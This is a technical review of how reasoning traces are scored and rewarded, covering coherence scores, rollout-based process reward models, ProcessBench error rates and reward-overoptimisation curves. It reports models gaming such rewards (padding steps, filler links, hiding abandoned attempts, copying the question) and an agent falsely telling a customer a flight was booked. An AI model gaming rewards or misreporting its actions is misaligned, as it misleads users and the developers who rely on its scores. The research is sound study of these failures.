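Kim and Yang found a correlation of 0.741 between TRACE and accuracy across 273 model-benchmark pairs, covering seven models and 39 benchmarks. For perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, the correlation was only 0.221. Within each model, TRACE's correlation across benchmarks was between 0.78 and 0.91. These results seem to conflict with the coherence study that found r = −0.172, and with earlier work on mazes, cited by Samineni and colleagues, in which formally checked validity did not correlate with correct answers.

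Question difficulty could explain much of the conflict. Models probably hedge and check themselves more on hard questions, which lowers TRACE, and they also get more of those questions wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones correctly, and its traces score 0.7 on every easy question and 0.5 on every hard one. Within either set, the score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the set with higher accuracy also has the higher score. Pooling the questions therefore gives a mean of 0.64 for right answers and 0.53 for wrong ones. Kim and Yang found gaps of 0.038 to 0.071 between right and wrong answers, but they also pooled different benchmarks and models within each subject.

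Comparing models on the same benchmark removes most of this effect. On AIME problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all averaged a TRACE score of about 0.58, but their accuracies were 32%, 72% and 92%. Across the published averages for all seven models, the correlation between TRACE score and accuracy is about 0.3 on AIME and about 0.9 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the GPQA result suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

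Kim and Yang also chose their good and bad transitions by trying several sets and keeping the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They don't mention testing the choice on separate data, so 0.741 is probably somewhat too high. Transitions account for only 30% of the score, which limits the likely bias.

The studies can therefore all be right. TRACE can predict which benchmarks are hard for a model, while a contradiction test or a formal validity check fails to predict which answers are correct. For selecting traces, a more useful test would compare correct and incorrect attempts by the same model at the same question.

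### TRACE as a reward

Kim and Yang also trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The reward was 2 for a correct answer, plus the TRACE score, plus up to 1 for length. A comparison run used the same reward without the TRACE score.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Accuracy and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

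Chance in the choice of test questions could explain the 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions the model was not trained on, but the gain of almost 7 points on GSM8K is too large for that.

The comparison run rewarded length as well as accuracy. GRPO compares the four responses to each question and scales their rewards by how much they vary. If all four are correct, their rewards in this run differ only because of length, so training reinforces the longer ones even when the differences are tiny. Adding TRACE weakens this effect, which could account for some of the improvement. A run with only the accuracy reward would help separate the two explanations, but Kim and Yang do not report one.

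### Distortions to expect from a coherence reward

In preliminary runs, Kim and Yang removed the accuracy reward. With TRACE as the only reward, the model's traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. With rewards for both TRACE and length, the traces became well structured but factually irrelevant. Restoring the accuracy reward reduced both problems. Developers who reward the form of a trace often keep an accuracy reward too, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for language consistency.

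Although these descriptions give no figures, they are the most direct evidence of the effects of rewarding structure but not correctness. The evidence is weaker for other distortions that follow from how coherence scores work.

| Distortion | Status |
|---|---|
| Very short traces | Observed in training with TRACE alone |
| Orderly but irrelevant reasoning | Observed in training with TRACE and length |
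| Smooth continuation of an early error | Observed in a scored trace, inferred for training |
| Restated premises | Inferred for training |
| Filler links | Inferred for training |

A model can easily satisfy a missing-premise check by copying the question's facts into every step. It can also add filler links, such as "using the result above, we can now proceed", which make neighbouring sentences look connected without adding an inference. Gao and colleagues' model padded its solutions with empty steps, but its reward was a sum of PRM scores, so that run is only indirect evidence about coherence rewards. TRACE gives no credit to a remark such as "Let's see", but a vague appeal to "basic principles" might pass as backing.

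Continuing smoothly from an error is probably the most serious of the three, because the resulting trace can look careful. In one of Kim and Yang's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly assumed that oxygen reacts faster in acidic solutions. It built an orderly argument on that assumption, announced a second check, repeated the assumption and confirmed the wrong answer. The trace scored 0.86, and the sentence repeating the assumption received full marks.

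A reward for avoiding contradictions could make this worse, because a model contradicts itself when it corrects an early mistake but not when it builds on that mistake.

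## Scoring utility

A utility score depends on where a step leads, whereas a coherence score depends on how well the step fits those before it. An early mistake that the model soon corrects may barely lower the utility score, but a coherent argument from a false assumption should score badly because it ends in a wrong answer.

### Progress and value

Lee and Hockenmaier describe two interpretations of utility. The first counts a step as useful if it makes progress along a known solution. Their example is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24, so a program can credit "5 + 7 = 12" because it appears in that solution. But a problem may have several solutions. "6 − 4 = 2" is an equally good start, since 5 + 7 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 24, but a program given only the first solution would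 mark it useless.

In the second interpretation, a step's utility is the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point, which reinforcement learning researchers call its value. Estimating it requires the correct answer but no written solution or human labels, and any line of reasoning that reaches that answer gets credit.

A value measures the chance of success after a step, not how much the step contributed. If a model has a 90% chance of success both before and after writing "Let us find the pattern", the step scores 0.9 even though it didn't improve that chance. This probably explains why the PRM in Gao and colleagues' padding experiment, which was trained on labels of this kind, gave 0.98 to the step "Understand pattern". Subtracting the value before a step from the value after it gives 0 when the chance of success stays the same, which is closer to what most people mean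 by progress.

### Estimating value with rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) made this second reading practical for language models. The method cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model, the completer, write several continuations, called rollouts. An answer checker then counts how many reach the correct answer. If 6 of 8 do, the soft estimate of the step's value is 0.75, while the hard estimate is 1 because it requires only one success.

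Neither number shows that the step is right. If a trace says that four pens at £3 cost £14, but six of eight continuations correct the error and reach the right answer of £8, the false step scores 0.75. A correct step in a very hard problem may score 0 because the completer cannot finish the solution. The score also depends on the completer, since a stronger one recovers from more mistakes. With eight rollouts, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 when the true value is 0.75.

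Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps of school mathematics by hand and found that hard estimates from four rollouts were 86% accurate. More rollouts made the hard labels worse, because a wrong step is labelled 1 if even one rollout recovers from it. If each rollout has a 10% chance of recovering, at least one will recover 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Soft estimates instead moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

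When the resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model to each of 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for a reward model that scored whole solutions and 39.4% for majority voting. As a reinforcement-learning reward, a smaller version raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a whole-solution reward model raised it to 31.3%. Before that training, selection by PRM was more accurate than majority voting on MATH, but afterwards it was slightly less accurate (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

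### Information about the answer

Utility can also be measured without rollouts, by how much a step helps another model predict the answer. The score is

log₂ [ g(answer | question, step) / g′(answer | question) ]

where g is a model trained to predict the answer from the question and the step, and g′ is one trained to predict it from the question alone. If the step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, it earns log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A step that merely states the answer raises the probability to 1 and earns log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. That is the maximum, so the best possible step is one that contains no reasoning at all.

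Scoring every step of a trace does not remove the problem. Suppose a single model predicts the answer after each step, and its probability for the correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.8, and finally to 1 when the trace states the answer. The steps score 1.32, 0.68 and 0.32 bits, which again add up to 2.3. Any trace that ends with the correct answer gets this total, whether or not the earlier steps derive it.

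*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) deals with leakage by putting the answer into the baseline. Its metric, also called REV, scores written explanations of answers to commonsense questions and similar tasks. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the baseline is the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model predicts the answer from this sentence alone, and another predicts it from the sentence plus the explanation. An explanation that only repeats the baseline scores about zero, while one that adds a reason can score higher. Two earlier metrics, based on prediction accuracy, gave quite high scores to bare restatements.

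The drawback of this solution, as *RORA* (2024) points out, is that the baseline also leaks the answer. If the first model already assigns the answer a probability of 95% from the baseline, even a perfect explanation can score at most log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits, so good and bad explanations become hard to tell apart. REV can also give a positive score to an explanation of a wrong answer if it adds new support for that answer. Its developers therefore present it as a complement to accuracy.

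*ReCEval* (2023) scores each step for informativeness and correctness. Informativeness measures how much new information the step adds that helps derive the model's answer, and correctness measures whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps. A step that simply states the answer might score well on informativeness, but it should score poorly on correctness unless earlier steps support it. Catching unsupported answers therefore depends on a validity score, which has the usual difficulties of scoring validity.

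### Right answers with wrong steps

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how often flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected evidence on this while building *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for evaluators. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four sets, ranging from school mathematics to olympiads. An evaluator has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The evaluator's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so an evaluator that approves everything scores 0.

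Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training labelled the solutions with the help of reference solutions. Each solution went to three annotators, and to a fourth and fifth if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed.

Half the solutions in each set have a correct final answer. The table shows how many of those contain an error anyway.

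| Problem set | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 51.8% |

Lee and Hockenmaier quote the 51.8% without its denominator, so it is easy to misread. The figure means that 259 of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers contained an error. Those 259 are 26% of all 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions in the benchmark, but that share is of little interest because the benchmark's builders fixed the balance of right and wrong answers.

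The errors include false statements, missing conditions and missing justifications. Missing justifications probably account for a good share of the 259, since a model solving an olympiad problem may guess a pattern from small cases and never prove it. Such a solution is incomplete, but its answer isn't down to luck, as it would be if two errors had cancelled out.

Other estimates vary widely. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20–40% of solutions with correct answers are flawed, across a range of language models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that such solutions are extremely rare on 500 MATH problems, where the human annotators of ProcessBench found a rate of 18.8%. The studies used different sets of models and different graders. The low estimate comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each solution with a reference. A lenient judge, stronger models or both could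 explain the gap. The rise in the rate with problem difficulty is better established than any single estimate, since ProcessBench shows it for every model whose solutions it includes.

### Rollout labels against human and LLM labels

If a wrong step can still lead to a right answer, a PRM trained on rollouts should be poor at finding wrong steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on rollout labels, LLM labels, and human labels from PRM800K. The rollout and LLM labels covered the same solutions. For the best-of-8 test, they averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

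| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| None (majority voting) | – | – | 66.2% |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors, although it had far fewer labels, and the PRM trained on rollout labels was worst. The order was reversed in best-of-8 selection, but only a point separated the best from the worst, and none of the three PRMs did as well as majority voting.

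The results for separate problem sets suggest why rollout labels did poorly. On school problems, the rollout-trained PRM was the best of the three, with an F1 of 74.0. On Omni-MATH its F1 fell to 19.8, and it accepted only 54% of the error-free solutions, compared with 86% for the PRM trained on human labels. A completer that can solve nearly every school problem will usually fail only when an earlier step is wrong. On an olympiad problem it often fails even when the earlier steps are correct, so those steps get bad labels. This would also explain another result from Zhang and colleagues, that rollout labels worked best when a single success in eight was enough to count a step as correct, and worse at every stricter threshold.

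Best-of-N hides the weakness because it rewards a PRM for picking right answers, however the model reached them. A PRM that correctly rejected all 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions would lose points in such a test. Most existing PRMs did badly when Zhang and colleagues ran them on those solutions. The small Skywork PRM, the success-predicting scorer from Tiwari and colleagues' training run, located the error in 14% of them, and a PRM trained on PRM800K did so in 28%. Several open PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step, where the answer usually is, in more than 40% of solutions, so they had come close to just checking answers.

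An outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters shows the same pattern. It scored 68.9% in best-of-8, close to the 69.3% of Zhang and colleagues' PRM of the same size, but its F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the LLM judge agreed on the location of the first error, about 40% of the original 860,000. A PRM trained on these was clearly better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Compared with using the judge alone, filtering therefore reduced the training data required but did not improve accuracy. The filter made little difference in best-of-8. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which used a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat majority voting by 1.4 points.

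*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports similar results. A PRM trained on automatically inferred labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the best overall result came from a PRM trained on large-scale step annotations.

The two kinds of PRM also need different aggregation rules. Multiplying the step scores makes no sense if each one is the probability of eventual success. A trace with a value of 0.8 after each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, but the product gives 51%. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for rollout-trained PRMs, while the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or LLM labels.

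### Outcome reward as the limiting case

Once a trace contains its answer, no continuation remains, so its value is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An outcome reward is therefore a utility score for the last step alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes such rewards as easy to obtain and scalable wherever a checker is available, which is a large part of their appeal.

Scoring the earlier steps by value gives more frequent feedback but does not change what counts as success. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem before it writes anything, 0.75 after its first step and 0.25 after its second, and then gives a wrong answer. The changes in value are +0.25, −0.5 and −0.25. They add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.5), and the total equals this difference for a trace of any length. With accurate values, a training algorithm can identify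 which step lowered the chance of success. But two traces that reach the correct answer to the same question earn the same total, even if only one of them is sound.

*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model answering a physics question about magnets. The picture showed two south poles facing each other, but the model described them as a north and a south pole that attract, and still chose the correct option. An outcome reward would reinforce the whole response, including the misreading. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes tended to make arithmetic and derivation errors. The model trained only on step rewards wrote longer traces that often contradicted themselves.

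### Whether the trace affects the answer

A trace can also be useless to the model that wrote it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to examine how often outcome training produces such traces.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on its trace. The trace is cut after its first k tokens (words or parts of words), and pₖ is the probability that the model then gives the answer it eventually gave. With T tokens in the full trace,

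CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near 0 means that the model was about as likely to give its answer before the reasoning as after it. This is evidence about faithfulness, because a trace that has no effect on the answer cannot reflect what produced it.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues deleted any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, then asked GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the question and the trace and once with only the trace. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without including every necessary step.

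The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic checkers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without reasoning, so they retrained it to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the immediate answers were no worse, and on average about 5 points more accurate. On the remaining tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. This is persuasive evidence that the low scores identified reasoning that didn't help the model answer.

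CIR has a weakness as a general measure because it averages over the length of the trace. Suppose the probability of the answer jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a single step. If the jump comes a tenth of the way through and the model spends the rest of the trace checking, CIR is about 0.03 (in bits). If the jump comes with a tenth of the trace left, CIR is about 0.25. The step matters equally in both cases, so a low CIR may mean only that the model solved the problem early.

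Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few reasoning traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before the outcome training. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, such as rotating matrices and small sudokus. Without the traces, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy around 0.3. With 64 traces, CIR rose to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65, and with 512, SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy rose to between 0.5 and 0.63 in the runs with more traces.

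The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into the trace, so that the verifier no longer needs to be given it. A stricter version of SR, which also removes paraphrases of the question, still showed a gain. CIR had no equivalent check, though a model could presumably raise it by delaying its decisive step. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters with no previous training in long reasoning, so the share of idle traces may be quite different in a large reasoning model.

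### Abandoned branches

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Feng, Kempe and colleagues measured how the approaches a model tries and then abandons relate to correct answers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of all steps marked this way. "Failed" here means abandoned, not wrong, so a trace that leads straight to a wrong answer can have a failed-step fraction of 0.

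The study covered ten models on competition mathematics and GPQA, with 16 traces per question. Feng and colleagues compared each trace only with other attempts by the same model at the same question. This removes the effect of question difficulty, which complicates TRACE's correlation with accuracy. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models on both mathematics and GPQA. Shorter traces and traces with less review of earlier steps also tended to be more accurate, but less consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did better on mathematics when it reviewed more.

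Feng and colleagues then ran two interventions. In the first, they sampled 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points over a random choice, more than selecting by length or amount of review did. They call this causal evidence, but selection doesn't change the traces, so the result shows only that the measure predicts correctness. They also don't compare it with majority voting, a much harder baseline to beat than a random choice.

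The second intervention provides better evidence of cause and effect. Feng and colleagues took 240 traces with wrong answers, cut each one off just after an abandoned branch and generated eight continuations. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
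|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

These percentages are rollout values, so the experiment directly measures how much an abandoned branch reduces a model's chance of success. Even after a model has rejected an approach, the text of the attempt seems to influence what it tries next. The measured effect is probably too large, because every trace in the sample had ended in a wrong answer. In traces that reached a correct answer, a failed attempt may have ruled something out, and deleting it could do harm.

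The lay summary of *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* recommends avoiding paths that derail the answer instead of writing more. This advice makes sense for choosing among finished traces or removing failed attempts from a model's context. Feng and colleagues did not train on the failed-step fraction, but if developers rewarded a low one, a model could achieve it by leaving its failed attempts out of the trace, much as it could raise a validity score.

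### When the answer is all that matters

Someone who only wants correct answers has little reason to worry about flawed reasoning when a problem has many possible answers and a reliable checker. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes its low rate of flawed solutions on MATH to the difficulty of reaching the right answer by accident. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of three PRMs, the one that was worst at finding errors was the best at choosing answers, and a simple vote was better still. On some of Yu and colleagues' tasks, a developer could have done without the trace.

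It holds less well when there are few possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also tested models that choose the better of two responses and write a critique to justify the choice. They often chose correctly but wrote a flawed critique. If a model judges half of the pairs properly and guesses the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct choices will be guesses. An outcome reward would reinforce the critiques for those guesses as strongly as the sound ones.

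It also does not hold when people use the reasoning itself, as they do with a proof. A student who copies one of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions will have the right final answer but an argument that a marker should reject.

Even a developer who cares only about accuracy may need to consider flawed traces during training. *FAPO* found that they were most common early on, when they helped the model reach correct answers it could not yet derive properly. They later became much rarer but did not disappear, and rewarding them in full at that stage could limit the model's progress by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

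## Checking whether a score still tracks quality

A score often goes on rising after it has stopped tracking quality, so a developer needs outside checks, in this order:

1. Before using the score, edit some traces and see whether it responds to logic or to style.
2. While using it, plot it against an independent measure at several levels of optimisation pressure.
3. Afterwards, read samples and score them with an evaluator that played no part in training.

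### Before use: edit the traces

One way to test a score is to take traces of known quality and make two altered copies of each. The score should stay the same for a copy that changes only the style and fall for a copy that only introduces a logical error. If the trace is "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 pounds. Maya gets 20 − 12 = 8 pounds back", the style edit might be "At £3 each, four pens come to £12, which leaves Maya £8 from her £20", and the logic edit might change the first 12 to 14.

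If a logic edit changes the first step's result to 14 but the second step still subtracts 12, an evaluator can detect the mismatch without checking the multiplication. Carrying the error through, so that the second step becomes 20 − 14 = 6, removes the mismatch but makes the answer wrong, so an evaluator that mostly checks answers will still lower the score. Both versions are worth making because the difference between their scores shows what the evaluator relies on.

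The size of the changes matters too. If rephrasing typically moves a score by 0.05 and a false step lowers it by 0.04, the score responds more to style than to correctness. It is also easy to include texts that other evaluators have wrongly scored highly, such as a bare promise to solve the problem or a correct solution with one step repeated twenty times. Neither should score higher than an ordinary correct solution.

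A developer should repeat the edits on traces from the trained model. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, rephrasing barely changed the scores of ordinary traces but removed 43% of the score gain from training.

### Counting the wrong steps that pass

The most important number from the logic edits is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong steps that the evaluator accepts. Average accuracy can hide a high false-pass rate because most steps in most datasets are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM with PRISM, the paper's retrained version of it, on PRMBench. The last column below combines the reported rates with the 73% share of correct steps in PRM800K.

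| Evaluator | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Accuracy if 73% of steps are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 95.4% | 69.3% | 78% |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% | 78% |

The Qwen PRM and PRISM have equal average accuracy, but the Qwen PRM accepts more than two thirds of the wrong steps, while PRISM accepts fewer than half.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the two kinds of mistake have different effects on best-of-N. Suppose an evaluator either accepts or rejects a whole trace. If p is the share of traces that are sound and α is the share of unsound traces it accepts, and it never rejects a sound one, the chance that the selected trace is sound approaches

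p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. With p = 0.3, this ceiling is 38% when α is 0.69, 48% when α is 0.47 and 90% when α is 0.05. Wrongly rejecting sound traces imposes no ceiling. If an evaluator rejects 90% of the sound traces but accepts no unsound ones, only 3% of samples pass, but a hundred samples will contain at least one pass 95% of the time, and that trace will be sound.

Comparing the PRMBench rates with the α in the formula requires caution, because the rates are for single steps and α is for whole traces. A trace with several wrong steps gives the evaluator several chances to catch one. False rejections may also do more harm in reinforcement learning than in selection, because they withhold reward from sound reasoning and so make it rarer. PRISM roughly tripled the false rejection rate, from 4% to 13%.

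PRISM learns from pairs of possible next steps after the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, and training widens the gap between their scores. To get more pairs without new labels, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong options, because they would come too early as the next step. This increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000. Such a step may be true, so these pairs probably train the PRM to score coherence as much as validity.

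PRISM beat the Qwen PRM in all their best-of-N comparisons, but the results of training with it were mixed. When each PRM supplied the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM gave higher accuracy on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) and slightly higher accuracy on MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly lower accuracy on two harder sets. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether either reward helped. The argument for counting false passes is therefore stronger for selection than for training.

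### Judges and fluent failures

LLM judges make the same mistake with records of an AI agent's actions, tool results and messages to the user. In one customer-service record from *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, the booking system returned a message that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. A judge with a generic rubric passed this record with high confidence.

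In RubricForge, the paper's method, a language model rewrites the rubric after seeing the records that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. The test set had 62 records, 52 of them failures. The judge passed nine failures with the generic rubric and six with the new one. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half as often. Those three records are the only ones on which the two rubrics gave different verdicts, so the paper's test, which finds no significant difference in overall agreement (p = 0.248), applies equally to the false passes. On a second benchmark, a simulated shop, the counts were 23 and 22 out of 47.

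The experiment gives stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedy. Adding four labelled examples to the generic rubric raised the false passes to 17 out of 52. Accuracy was also a poor guide. A rule that marked every record as a failure would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for RubricForge and 73% for the generic rubric, but would have found none of the ten successes. Each rubric found only two. The judge and the agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so a stronger judge may well do better.

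### During use: plot the score against something else

Once selection or training begins, the developer should plot the score and an independent measure together at several levels of optimization pressure. For best-of-N, these could be N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For reinforcement learning, they are checkpoints (saved versions of the model), spaced closely near the start of training. The independent measure might be human marks on a few hundred steps or, if the reward is a step score, accuracy on withheld problems.

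One pool of n traces per question is enough to estimate the quality of best-of-N for every N up to n. If the traces are sorted from lowest to highest score and no scores tie, the trace in position i has the highest score in a random subset of N with probability C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the independent measure with these probabilities as weights gives the expected quality of best-of-N. In a pool of four with N = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

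### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied preference reward models. These predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human judgments at every point on a curve was too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these pairs. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

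They measured optimisation by how far it moved the distribution of outputs. If π₀(y) is the probability of output y before optimisation and π(y) is its probability afterwards, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is 0 if nothing has changed. The distance d is its square root. For best-of-N, using natural logarithms,

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

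and the true reward, measured from its starting level, follows

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws outweigh it. The slope is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where R = 1.25.

| N | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
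| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, but after about 1,400 samples a higher score means worse output on average. The peak is quite flat, so 10,000 samples give the same true reward as 256, and the extra samples are wasted. With these values, the true reward would not fall back to its starting level until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

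Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and used far more KL for the same gain, so comparing the two methods by KL is unfair. They looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Penalizing KL acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given KL, although this may depend on the training settings.

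### What later work has confirmed and limited

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-N pressure increases. The reward may rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, so testing only N = 1 and N = 64 could miss the turn. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the KL formula as an upper bound, so a plot that uses it may overstate how far selection has moved the output.

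A KL distance that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

The safe distance also depends on how many labels the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons, and N up to 8,192. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

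σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation has nothing more to gain from the labels. The peaks in the experiment grew roughly in line with √log M. This is very slow growth, since a hundredfold increase from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter.

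The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation and √log M explained 99.2%, while √M explained only 80.3%. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, so their results don't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts. Their gold standard was also a model, and they reweighted existing samples instead of training a new policy. Both sets of curves are for whole answers, so someone scoring traces can use them to decide what to plot but has to measure where the peak is.

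### A diagnostic that shared the reward's features

An independent measure is easy to get wrong, as Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment shows. Their reward was the sum of three surface features, weighted 1.0 for citations, 0.7 for legal terms and 0.3 for length. They measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped it at three.

After training, the model's accuracy fell on all 16 yes-or-no legal tasks, which had 20 questions each. The drops ranged from 15 to 75 percentage points, and accuracy reached zero on nine tasks. On the roughly 35 questions that the model answered in the proper format, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. This is weak evidence that it kept its ability, because the sample is small and accuracy on properly formatted answers fell on another test set.

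Measures based on correct answers quickly showed the problem. Between updates 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between reward and correctness over a moving window. It stayed near 0 and ended at −0.02, so the gains in reward were unrelated to correctness.

Their Confidence Theater Score did much worse. It was supposed to detect a model that only looked competent, but it used the same three features as the reward, so it was bound to agree with the reward and could not provide an independent check on quality. In practice it depended almost entirely on length. Its average rose from 0.84 to 0.98, by which point nearly every response was at the ceiling and the score could not separate good responses from bad ones.

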